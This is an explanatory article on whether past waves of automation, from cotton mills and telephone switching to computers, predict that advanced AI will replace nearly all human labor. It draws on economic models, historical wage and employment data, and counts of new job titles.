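# Whether past automation predicts near-total replacement of human labor by advanced AI

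## What would it mean for AI to replace labor as a whole rather than task by task?

Automation means using machines or software to do a task that people used to do. Earlier automation, from the mechanical loom to the office computer, took over particular tasks, and people moved to other work, much of it new. Artificial intelligence (AI) might do the same on a larger scale, or it might advance until machines can do almost any task an economy needs, including tasks nobody has yet invented. Economists, AI companies and forecasters disagree about how relevant the history of automation is to machines that general.

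Forecasts of AI's effect on unemployment differ widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. The bank Goldman Sachs expected it to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* attributes the gap to two disagreements, one over how capable AI will become and the other over how quickly it will spread through the economy.

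### Tasks, jobs and the labor share

A task is a unit of work that goes into producing something, such as checking an invoice or lifting a patient out of bed, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Machines can therefore take over a lot of work without eliminating any job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* similarly argues that AI will take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

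The effect of automation on a job depends on which tasks are automated, which a simple count of tasks doesn't show. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the labor economist David Autor (2026) contrasts ride-hailing with accounting. Software replaced ride-hailing drivers' expertise in knowing the streets but left them the driving, whereas it took over accountants' supporting chores and left them the work that requires expertise.

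Jobs can also disappear because fewer people can produce the same output. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what some 35 people did at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when he ran it. On that estimate, the council would still need about ten people.

The labor share is the fraction of national income or output that goes to workers as wages, salaries or benefits. In the United States it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to the official figures that Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, cite. An identity ties it to pay:

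average wage = labor share × output per worker

Wages can rise even as labor's share of output falls, if output grows enough, so a falling labor share does not prove that workers are getting poorer.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which producers use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When the elasticity is exactly one, known as the Cobb-Douglas case, each task keeps a fixed share of total spending however cheap it becomes. When it is below one, each task is essential, and spending shifts toward whatever stays scarce. When it is above one, spending shifts toward whatever gets cheap.

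Autor and Kausik cite studies that put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital between 0.5 and 1.5. Their own estimate for the United States is 0.92, based on data from 1954 to 2019, so it reflects the machines in use in those years. A machine that could do everything a worker does would be a perfect substitute, and the elasticity would be infinite.

### How automation lowers and raises the demand for labor

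The standard way to think about this is the task model that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed from 2018 on. In the model, output comes from a range of tasks, each performed by either labor or capital (here, machines and software). *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), a simulation study that builds on the model, assigns each task to labor or capital according to their relative efficiency at it. If the tasks are ordered from those where machines have the greatest advantage to those where people do, capital performs the tasks up to some cut-off and labor performs the rest. Automation moves the cut-off toward the human end.

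Automating a task has two opposing effects on the demand for labor. The displacement effect lowers demand because machines take over work that people did. The productivity effect raises demand for labor in the remaining tasks because automation makes production cheaper and increases output. For example, a bank that saves money by automating cash counting can open more branches and hire more people to do the other work there.

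Acemoglu and Restrepo add a reinstatement effect, the rise in demand for labor when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. If machines do a new task more cheaply from the start, output may grow, but the task adds no demand for labor. MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* reports that Autor described the same channels at a *Wall Street Journal* debate in June 2026: technology automates, it complements, and it creates new work.

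*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) expresses the effect of more AI on wages as the rise in output per worker (the productivity effect) minus the fall in labor's share of income (the displacement effect). Which effect is larger depends on how readily AI substitutes for labor. If a unit of AI capital replaces a fixed number of workers, the displacement effect is larger and the wage falls. If AI and labor complement each other, as the paper assumes in its baseline, output per worker and the wage both rise while income still shifts toward the owners of capital. So knowing AI's productivity is not enough to predict whether wages will rise or fall, even when labor's share of income is sure to fall.

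### What machines can do, what they do cheaply, and what firms use

People often conflate three claims about AI and work: that a machine can do a task to an acceptable standard (capability), that it does the task for less than a person would charge (cost), and that firms have handed the task over to it (adoption). Each can be true of a task without the next being true.

Furman's estimate about the Council of Economic Advisers is a claim about capability. Most measures of exposure are too. They estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. People often mistakenly quote them as forecasts of job losses.

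The cost of using AI includes more than the price of running the software. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models how an organization chooses between a person and an AI system for a given task, based on both cost and risk. An AI system that drafts contracts for pennies is expensive if a lawyer must reread every clause, or if one bad clause loses a client. The paper treats this choice as the step between exposure to AI and labor market outcomes, and leaves out how tasks make up jobs and how workers move between occupations.

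Adoption takes time even when the savings are obvious. Electricity took decades to adopt because businesses had to redesign their buildings and workflows around it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei expected AI to be as capable as all humans within two years, but to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five, because the capability would take a while to spread.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported in July 2026 that no job in the US Labor Department's occupational database has all of its tasks handled by Claude, the company's AI model. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this finding with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's description of AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". But a record of what people use Claude for is mainly evidence about adoption.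 It is evidence about capability only to the extent that users would have given Claude the missing tasks if it could do them, and little can be inferred from it about later models.

### Two outcomes

In partial automation, machines take over some tasks while people remain necessary for many others, old or new. Near-total replacement means that machines can do almost every task, including new ones, at lower cost than people at today's wages. Because this definition is based on capability and cost rather than adoption, near-total replacement could arrive some years before firms finish adopting the machines.

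The words "at today's wages" are needed because wages can change. If machines undercut people in every job, people could still find work by accepting lower pay in the niches where their disadvantage is smallest. In an interview with Transformer, the economist Anton Korinek accepted that such niches might exist but warned that their pay could fall below what anyone can live on. Near-total replacement could therefore take the form of very low wages instead of mass unemployment, or of many people leaving work if they have another source of income.

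It also differs in kind from a large dose of partial automation. Autor presents the change as a phase transition, which a simplified version with one group of workers makes clear. Let $Q$ be compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems, and $L$ the amount of labor. While some tasks still need people, output is

$$Y = Q^{1-\alpha}L^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks in which labor is the bottleneck. An extra worker adds $\alpha Y/L$ to output. With $\alpha$ and the workforce constant, that contribution grows as fast as the economy does, whether $\alpha$ is 50% or 5%. If everyone stayed at home, production would stop.

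Once automated systems can complete every task, output becomes

$$Y = A(Q + \kappa L)$$

where $A$ is output per unit of compute and $\kappa$ is the compute that one worker's labor saves. An extra worker now adds $A\kappa$, a constant. The economy can grow a thousandfold by adding computers and that number does not change. There is still plenty of work for people to do, as Autor remarks, but it no longer matters whether people do it.

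### The arithmetic of the last few tasks

Automating some tasks can be harmless at one stage and drastic at another, as a small example shows. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with 100 equally weighted tasks and a fixed number of workers, buyers spend 1% of their money on each task no matter who performs it, so labor's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do.

Suppose people do 60 tasks and machines take over 6 of them. The labor share drops from 60% to 54%. By the wage identity, wages rise only if output grows by more than 60/54 − 1, or about 11%. An economy growing at 2% a year takes between five and six years to grow that much.

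Now suppose people do 6 tasks and machines take over 5 of them. The labor share drops from 6% to 1%, and output must grow more than sixfold before wages rise at all. At 2% growth a year, that takes about ninety years. Machines take over fewer tasks than in the previous example, but the required output growth rises from 11% to 500% because it depends on the proportion of the remaining human tasks that machines take.

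The newly automated tasks alone could hardly produce a sixfold rise in output. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, doubling the quantity of a task with a 1% weight raises output by only 0.7%. If every other task stayed unchanged, five such tasks would each have to become $6^{20}$ times as plentiful, or more than three million billion times, to raise output sixfold. In the 60-task case, each of the six newly automated tasks would have to become only about six times as plentiful, which is ordinary for a machine. Late in the process, wages therefore depend on a build-up of machines across the whole economy. Korinek and Donghyun Suh model this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where wages depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation, and collapse if automation gets too far ahead.

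New tasks can restore the labor share, an effect called reinstatement. Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and lose six to machines. If six new tasks then appear that people do more cheaply than machines, and six old machine tasks fall out of use, people are back to 60 tasks and the labor share returns to 60%. But if people are down to one task and machines also do every new task more cheaply, the labor share stays at 1% no matter how many new tasks are invented.

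These numbers depend on the Cobb-Douglas assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. With an elasticity below one, spending would shift toward the tasks that machines had not made cheap, and people doing 6 tasks could earn well over 6% of income. They could earn less than 6% if the elasticity were above one.

Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share of income that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share was above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, so more automation would have raised average wages. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share was associated with a wage gain of about 2.4%, and the declining share accounted for roughly 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

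This is a good reason not to interpret the falling labor share as a move toward replacement, but it doesn't justify expecting wages to keep rising as the share nears zero. In their framework, a labor share of zero means a wage of zero, so wages must eventually fall as the share declines. The result also assumes that technology or investment caused the decline. If companies' market power caused it instead, they expect wages to fall.

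### Two extrapolations from one history

Both sides of the dispute appeal to a trend, and each trend is real enough to make the argument sound finished before it is. Written out, the case that work will come back runs like this:

1. Each earlier wave of automation took tasks away from people.
2. Demand for labor later recovered, as output grew and new tasks appeared.
3. It recovered because people could still do many tasks, old and new, better or more cheaply than machines.
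4. AI will leave people many such tasks too. *(Disputed)*
5. So demand for labor will recover again.

The case that machines will end with nearly everything runs like this:

1. Machines have taken over a growing share of the tasks that people once did.
2. AI will keep improving until it can do almost all the rest. *(Disputed)*
3. Machines will also do most new tasks more cheaply than people, and will learn them sooner. *(Disputed)*
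4. Firms will in time use whatever is cheaper. *(Disputed mainly as to speed)*
5. So machines will end up with nearly all tasks.

Goldman Sachs, the McKinsey Global Institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rely on the record of labor demand recovering after past automation, Transformer reports. Goldman says predictions that technology will reduce the need for labor have "a long history but a poor track record". The OECD was more cautious in 2023, saying the challenge might be bigger this time. But the record shows only that demand for labor came back. Applying it to AI requires the further assumption that people will keep an advantage in many tasks, which past recoveries alone can't support because no earlier machine tested it.

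Some skeptics argue directly that humans will keep doing much of the work. Kweilin Ellingrud of McKinsey sees "huge swaths of the economy" where generative AI will not take over even most of the work for a long time, if ever. Skeptics point in particular to physical work in unpredictable surroundings.

The opposite argument also has a gap, because the share of tasks that machines do can keep rising without ever coming near 100%. It could go from 40% to 50%, then 55%, then 57.5%, approaching a ceiling of 60%. People who expect near-total replacement mostly rule out such a ceiling because of what they think AI is, and rely less on the long trend. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that AI could do to intelligence what engines did to muscle, which lost most of its value once machines were stronger. Korinek holds that intelligent machines will learn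 the new jobs as well, leaving displaced workers "nothing to switch to". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues that if AI improves fast enough, it will pick up skills before people can retrain into them. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organization METR, says only that nobody knows where the ceiling is, which is a reason to doubt confident predictions of either recovery or replacement.

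Amodei has argued both sides of this question. In January 2026, he described AI as a general substitute for labor. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that he invoked the Jevons paradox, in which efficiency can expand demand, and Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that a system's slowest component limits its speed. On this view, if AI does 90% of a job, people concentrate on the other 10% and get far more done. This argument describes partial automation and holds only while AI can't do the remaining 10%. By June, according to Lichtenberg, Amodei was saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". McCrory expects no noticeable AI-driven rise in unemployment over the next year, but grants that standard models allow for something far more extreme if AI begins to automate innovation itself.

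Some of the disagreement is only about timing. Acemoglu estimated in late 2024 that AI would be ready to take over, or heavily assist, about 5% of jobs within a decade, and Goldman also doubts that there will be large job losses in the next ten years. Wildeford worries that it will be hard "to avoid unemploying the entire American workforce", but he sets no time limit. Even Amodei's forecasts imply a first phase of partial automation. If adoption is slow, a decade without large job losses would be consistent with either argument, and the remaining disagreement would be about which tasks machines can eventually do and at what cost.

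## What happened to workers in earlier waves of automation?

The expectation that work will return after automation is based on a few episodes, mostly in Britain and the United States. Workers as a group were better off in the long run, but recovery sometimes took longer than a working life and often benefited people other than those who had lost work to machines.

### Cotton

Cotton was the first large industry to mechanize. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) traces the opposite experiences of its spinners and weavers. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut that to 300 hours. Cheap yarn created work for weavers, who still used handlooms at home, and many former spinners took up weaving. In the good years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings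 for a four-day week.

The number of power looms in Britain then grew from about 2,400 in 1813 to 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. A handloom weaver's average weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, which, after allowing for prices, was about a quarter of what weavers had earned at their peak. Employment figures alone would not have shown this fall in earnings, because the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000 over the same years and was still about that high in the early 1830s. Weavers stayed in the trade because they had few other jobs to go to. Power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820.

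The power loom probably caused only part of the fall in handloom weavers' earnings. Most of the fall came before 1820, when handloom weavers still outnumbered power looms by about 17 to one and the early machines were hardly faster than a handloom. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to enter, so too many people entering the trade may also have lowered earnings.

The economic historian Robert Allen found a milder version of the same thing in the economy as a whole. He called it Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class came out in 1845. British output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage grew by only 12% (Allen 2009, *Engels' pause*). Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Wages did catch up, but a worker born in 1780 would have seen little of the gain.

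Allen explains both phases through saving. The new technology needed a lot of capital, and capital was scarce, so the rate of profit rose from near 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Labor's share of income fell from about 60% to about half. Owners of capital saved and invested part of their larger profits. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up with what the technology required, and wages began to grow in line with output. Investment raises wages in this way only if the extra capital makes workers more productive, as it did when every new mill needed workers to run it.

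In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes both the size and the meaning of the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in wages. Newer estimates of national output imply that output per worker grew about 38% from 1780 to 1840, while real wages grew 18% when adjusted with Allen's own index of living costs. Two rival wage series, one by Gregory Clark and one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, show gains of 46.5% and 35%, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

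His more important objection is about which prices to use when adjusting wages. Living standards depend on money wages divided by the prices of what workers buy, but calculating labor's share of income requires the prices of what the country produces. The two sets of prices diverged because British exports, especially cotton cloth, became much cheaper. When adjusted by the prices of what the country produced, wages roughly kept pace with output, and labor's share was 55.8% in 1800 and 60.2% in 1860. Profits' share of income also grew over the period, but mainly at the expense of landowners.

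Crafts also points out that Britain's population was growing about three times as fast as it had before 1770. Based on how wages had responded to population growth in the past, that alone should have pushed real wages down by about a quarter by 1820. They rose slightly instead, which was a good result by comparison.

The point about prices is almost a matter of arithmetic and is hard to reject. People now tend to cite Engels' pause as a precedent for the fear that AI will move income from workers to the owners of machines, but it is a shaky one. Real wages did grow slowly until about the 1830s, and nobody disputes the collapse in weaving.

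### Farms, cloth and the role of demand

About 41% of American workers farmed in 1900. The share fell to 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 2% in 2000, according to White House figures that Quartz (2026) cites. Farm workers and their children moved into factories, services and professions, including some that did not exist when the tractor arrived.

Farm mechanization began well before the tractor. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, labor's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Total demand for labor still rose. Economic activity shifted toward industry, where labor's share of income was higher than in farming and grew from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

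Mechanization shrank farm employment, but employment in cotton mills grew for most of a century as they mechanized. Faster productivity growth on farms can't explain the difference, because in the United States output per worker grew by about 2.5% a year in corn, oats and wheat in the second half of the nineteenth century, and by about 3% in cotton textiles. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, attributes the growth of cotton employment to demand.

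Suppose output per worker doubles, wages stay put and competition passes the savings on to buyers. The price halves. Each yard of cloth now takes half as much labor, so employment holds steady only if people buy twice as much cloth. If they buy three times as much, employment rises by 50%. If they buy 20% more, it falls by 40%. For small changes, with wages and incomes held fixed, the rule is

% change in employment = (ε − 1) × % change in output per worker

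where ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Automation adds jobs in an industry when ε is above one and removes them when it is below one.

Bessen argues that ε changes because people have many uses for cloth and value some more than others. When cloth is expensive, most people can afford only the most valuable uses, such as a first set of clothes. When the price falls, they buy much more, including cloth for uses such as curtains. Once most of those wants are met, further price cuts add few sales. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so, leaving trade aside, the industry needed a little over three times as many workers. Employment fell in the twentieth century. The broadwoven textile industry had more than 300,000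 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and the number in steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports account for some of the decline, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, finds the same rise and fall in car making, and infers that current technologies will shrink some industries while others grow. This inference is reasonable for partial automation, but the model assumes that every yard of cloth still needs some labor, and Bessen sets aside complete replacement as a separate and historically rare case. Rising demand protects employment only while production still needs people. If a mill needs nobody, people can buy a thousand times as much cloth without adding any weaving jobs.

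Bank tellers went through a similar rise and fall much faster. American banks began installing cash machines around 1970. As Bessen recounted in 2015, the average urban branch had about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but branches had become cheaper to run and banks opened about 40% more of them, which offset most of the cut. The country had roughly half a million tellers in 1980 and slightly more in 2010. Cash machines had taken over one of a teller's tasks, but customers then moved to banking on their phones, and many no longer had a reason to visit a branch. Banks closed branches, and by the early 2020s only about 350,000 tellers were left. People who cite tellers as proof that automation creates jobs often leave out this later decline.

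### Telephone operators

The best evidence on which workers automation harms comes from the automation of telephone switching. In 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women, and AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network, was the country's largest employer. By 1940, AT&T had installed dial phones and mechanical switches across more than half of its network, one city at a time.

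In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compare how employment changed in cities that had switched to dial telephone service and in cities that had not. The timing varied even between similar places. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. The main sample covers 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. Larger cities tended to switch first, so the comparison adjusts for city size.

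After a city's telephone exchanges were automated, the number of young women working as operators there fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately. These jobs made up about 2% of employment for young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired. Because turnover was high, automation may have eliminated what would have been the first job for as many as 10% to 15% of the women in some cohorts.

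Feigenbaum and Gross followed women who were already operators across censuses, using family trees compiled by amateur genealogists to trace those who married and changed their names. They compared each operator with similar working women from her own neighborhood. Ten years later, operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

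Young women who came of age after the switch did much better, and were as likely to work as earlier cohorts had been. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants for lower pay. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as a sign of new work. The two also found no fall in wages, although wage data for the period are limited.

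The estimate for these later cohorts is less precise than the headline suggests. The share of young women in work rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points after a switch, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, while the loss of operator jobs came to 0.66 points. Employment is unlikely to have fallen by as much as the number of operator jobs lost, but these figures don't quite rule it out. The recovery also depended on economic conditions. In cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, and where the Great Depression had left demand weak, more jobs appear to have been lost than created.

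Feigenbaum and Gross think the automation of telephone operators' work is informative about modern automation because it was so abrupt and so plainly replaced labor, yet local economies adjusted. They grant that it affected a small share of all employment compared with what software or AI might affect. Another difference is that a mechanical switch could only connect calls. A young woman who could no longer become an operator could become a typist, because no machine of the 1930s could do a typist's job.

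### Computers and the slowdown after 1987

Computers were good at routine work that followed explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, filing and controlling machine tools. Much of this work paid middling wages. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) find in *Technology and Labor Markets* that after 1980 new technology affected occupations in the middle of the pay scale significantly more than those at the top or bottom. Based on their evidence, the hollowing-out of the middle probably began decades earlier and sped up as computers spread.

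Jobs did not run out in earlier waves of automation, but the affected workers fared worse. *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us About Technology and Work*, from MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, reports that automation since 1980 has lowered the real wages of the workers it affected. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the American workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and birthplace, and found that groups that lost more of their tasks to automation did worse on wages.

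In 2019 the same two economists published an estimate of how the balance between automation and new tasks had shifted across the US economy. They start from total pay per head of population, which equals output per head times labor's share. For each industry, they then remove the part of the change in labor's share that changes in wages and the cost of capital can explain. They interpret the remainder as a change in how tasks are divided between workers and machines. Over five-year windows, they count an unexplained fall in labor's share of an industry's income as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement.

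| Average per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total pay per head | 2.5% | 1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 points | +1.54 points |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 points | −0.70 points |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 points | +0.35 points |

In the four decades after the Second World War, automation reduced demand for labor at a substantial rate, but new tasks restored almost exactly as much. After 1987, automation reduced demand faster and new tasks restored it more slowly. The resulting shortfall of 0.35 percentage points a year lowered demand for labor by about 10% over thirty years. In manufacturing, automation alone reduced demand by about 1.1 percentage points a year.

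These figures come from a residual, so they can also reflect other things that change an industry's labor share. Moving work abroad affects them, as Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge, and a change in employers' power over wages could too. When they compared the residual with separate measures, it tended to show a shift away from labor in industries with more robots and more routine work, and toward labor in industries with more new job titles.

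Weaker productivity growth also accounts for most of the slowdown in pay, about 0.9 of the 1.2 points in the table. Acemoglu and Restrepo connect the two through what they call "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which displace workers while barely lowering costs. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces has the full displacement effect but almost no productivity effect to offset it. Near-total replacement by very capable AI would be a different problem, because productivity gains would be large but workers would have few tasks left through which to benefit from them.

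New tasks for workers kept pace with automation for the forty years before 1987 but fell behind over the next thirty, so it is hard to assume that this process, called reinstatement, will always offset automation. American unemployment was still below 5% in 2017. As with the handloom weavers, the harm showed up in pay rather than in the number of people working.

### Which occupations gained

Schmidt and colleagues also use patents to study a longer period. They had a language model describe the tasks in each US census occupation for every decade from 1850 to 2010, then measured how closely the text of new patents resembled each description. For instance, a patent for an automatic telephone exchange matches the tasks of telephone operators, and a patent for a refrigerator matches those of ice dealers. An occupation counts as highly exposed if its tasks resemble many new patents.

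Employment grew more slowly in occupations that were more exposed to new technology. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure was associated with growth 11 to 13 percentage points lower over the following decade. That is a modest part of the variation, since the standard deviation of growth across occupations was about 75%. Results were similar when patenting in each field was predicted from earlier breakthroughs in the fields that feed into it, a test of whether technology was the cause. There was no clear effect between 1880 and 1920, perhaps because factory machines of the time complemented workers more, or because the census changed how it classified jobs. Most of the study's conclusions are based on the period since 1910.

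Among occupations with the same average exposure to a new technology, employment held up better when the technology affected only some of an occupation's tasks, by about 6 or 7 points per standard deviation. Schmidt and colleagues explain this by workers shifting their time to the tasks the machine could not do. This protection depends on the remaining tasks, so a technology that improved at all of an occupation's tasks together would remove it.

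Over the twentieth century, these forces moved employment toward occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. Technology that resembled manual tasks was consistently associated with job losses. Technology that resembled cognitive tasks was associated with job gains until the 1960s and with losses afterwards, when computers began to replace mental work as well as support it. Technology that resembled interpersonal tasks had no consistent link to job gains or losses.

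They expect AI to reverse part of the pattern and favor less educated, lower-paid and more male occupations, because they assume it will mainly take over cognitive tasks that need little experience. Their forecast covers which occupations will gain relative to others, not whether there will be enough work overall. The change of sign in the 1960s is a problem for anyone who extrapolates from history. In 1950, decades of data would have supported a forecast that machines would keep raising demand for cognitive work, but that forecast would have been wrong within about twenty years.

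### Predictions that machines would end work

People have long predicted mass joblessness, and so far none of these predictions has come true. They failed for different reasons, and some warnings that people now count as failures were about something else.

The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines from 1811 on, feared for their own trades. Their fears proved largely right for skilled textile workers such as the handloom weavers, but would have been wrong as a forecast for the British economy as a whole.

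Classical economists David Ricardo, Thomas Malthus and Karl Marx expected real wages to stay flat as capitalism developed. Ricardo and Malthus thought any rise in wages would cause population growth that reversed it, and Marx thought labor-saving machinery would hold down demand for workers. Allen's figures suggest all three described their own times quite well. But investment then caught up with the new technology, and the real wage more than doubled between 1840 and 1900.

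In 1930 John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", which occurs when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He expected the problem to be temporary while the economy adjusted. Mass unemployment did follow, but mainly because spending collapsed in the Depression, and it disappeared once demand returned.

The closest precedent for present fears is *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum that a group of American academics and activists sent to President Lyndon Johnson in 1964. It warned that computers combined with automatic machinery would need less and less human labor. Unemployment then fell from about 5% to 3.5% by 1969. The economy was booming, and employers still needed people for almost everything because computers could do little besides calculate and keep records.

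More recently, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne warned that computerization put a "substantial share of employment" at risk in the near future. They were estimating how many jobs were exposed to automation, but many readers took the estimate as a forecast of layoffs. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that new technology could eliminate between 400 million and 800 million jobs worldwide by 2030. It is too early to call that estimate wrong.

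The forecasts that did fail rested on mistakes that are easy to repeat. Forecasters either overestimated how many tasks machines could do or overlooked the demand that cheaper production and rising incomes would create for the tasks left to people.

### The small-sample problem

There have been perhaps five or six waves of automation, depending on how they are divided. If there were five, and demand for labor recovered after each, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few trials, gives a probability of (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86%, that it will recover after the next. This estimate is generous because it treats the waves as independent draws from a single process, although several overlapped within the same economy, and AI as one more draw.

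Additional cases of the same kind would not fix this. Compare two rules that someone might take from the record. One is that demand for labor recovers after automation. The other is that it recovers as long as people keep an advantage in many tasks. Spinning machines, power looms, tractors, dial exchanges, cash machines and computers all left most human tasks alone, so both rules predict recovery every time. By Bayes' rule,

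odds after seeing the record = odds before × (probability of the record under one rule ÷ its probability under the other)

and the fraction in brackets is about one. A hundred recoveries of this kind would leave the odds between the two rules where they started. The rules disagree only about a machine that can do nearly everything, and the record contains no such machine.

Economists have wrongly generalized from one wave of automation to the next, a much smaller step than generalizing to advanced AI. After riots in 1779, workers stopped resisting spinning machinery because weaving soon employed the displaced spinners. According to the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, many economists concluded that introducing new machinery would be "a similarly painless process in every case". Ricardo held roughly this view. He wrote in 1817 that no machine entirely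 superseded human labor and told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for it. By then, handloom weavers' earnings had already collapsed, and no growing trade had absorbed them as weaving had absorbed the spinners.

By 1821 Ricardo had changed his mind about machinery, probably because of the weavers. He added a chapter on the subject to his *Principles of Political Economy*, and in a letter that year he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labor did, there would be no demand for labor. Machinery has never been able to do all that work in the two centuries since, so his claim remains untested.

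A common objection is that earlier generations also thought their machines were different. People have repeatedly overestimated what new machines could do, and anyone impressed by AI should allow for the same error. But this objection only addresses whether AI will meet Ricardo's condition, that machines can do all the work people do, and not what would happen to workers if it did. There have also been fewer relevant false alarms than it seems. The Luddites were worried about textiles and Keynes about the speed of change, and neither claimed that machines would soon do every kind of work. "The Triple Revolution", a memorandum from 1964, came much closer to that claim, but it was wrong about the computers of its day, which could not even answer a letter.

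## How much new work has technology created, and who would do it next time?

After earlier waves of automation, many people found work with job titles or tasks that had not existed before. Economists call this "new work." By recent counts, it is common enough to explain part of labor's recovery. Whether it would help again depends on whether people or machines do the new tasks.

### Counting new job titles

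Most of the evidence comes from a US Census Bureau index of about 35,000 job titles, grouped into a few hundred broader occupations. People who fill in the census describe their job in their own words, and coders look up each description in the index. When coders keep seeing a description that fits no title, they report it to managers, who add a title if the job is distinct and common enough. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

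Successive editions therefore form an accidental record of new work. In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, Lin (2009) compared editions of the index and of a similar Labor Department dictionary, and used government documents to exclude titles that officials had merely renamed or moved. Of the 30,900 titles in the 2000 index, 840 were new since 1990.

A list of titles does not show how many people hold each one, and public census files give only the broader occupation. Lin filled the gap with an assumption:

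workers in new work = workers in the occupation × (new titles ÷ all titles)

If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method counts 5% of its workers as doing new work. That is right only if new titles have as many workers, on average, as old ones. Lin checked this assumption against a 1971 survey that recorded detailed titles and found that most of the new titles had few workers or none. However, the survey came six years before the list that introduced those titles. Lin was comparing cities, so an overcount mattered little as long as it was similar in all of them.

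In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) used the census index of job titles from 1930 to 2018 to estimate that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. These figures would overstate the share of jobs created by technology, because many of the new titles, such as "tattooer" and "drama therapist", owe more to changing tastes and rising incomes, and many others are specialties within an old trade.

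### Matching workers to titles

The same four economists later obtained workers' own descriptions of their jobs. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 18 million responses from 2011 to 2023 to the American Community Survey, a large yearly census survey. Software matched each description to the closest title in the same occupation. By this count, 18.3% of workers had titles introduced since 1970, compared with 32.8% by the older method.

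Both methods give about 39% for technicians. For sales workers, the older method gives 45% and the direct count only 7%, presumably because many new sales titles describe niches with few workers. For health services, the direct count is higher, at 54% compared with 43% by the older method. The direct count is probably a little low, because the team treated doubtful matches as old work.

The 60% figure now needs this correction. If the older method exaggerates by the same proportion over the longer period, the true share of 2018 workers in job titles added since 1940 would be about a third. This is a rough guess, because titles added in the 1940s have had more time to gain or lose workers.

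In the complete 1950 census, Autor and colleagues found that 7.2% of workers held job titles introduced since 1930. That is about 3.6% of workers per decade, compared with 3.7% for titles introduced since 1970. They warn against reading this as a constant pace, because employment in a new title does not grow linearly.

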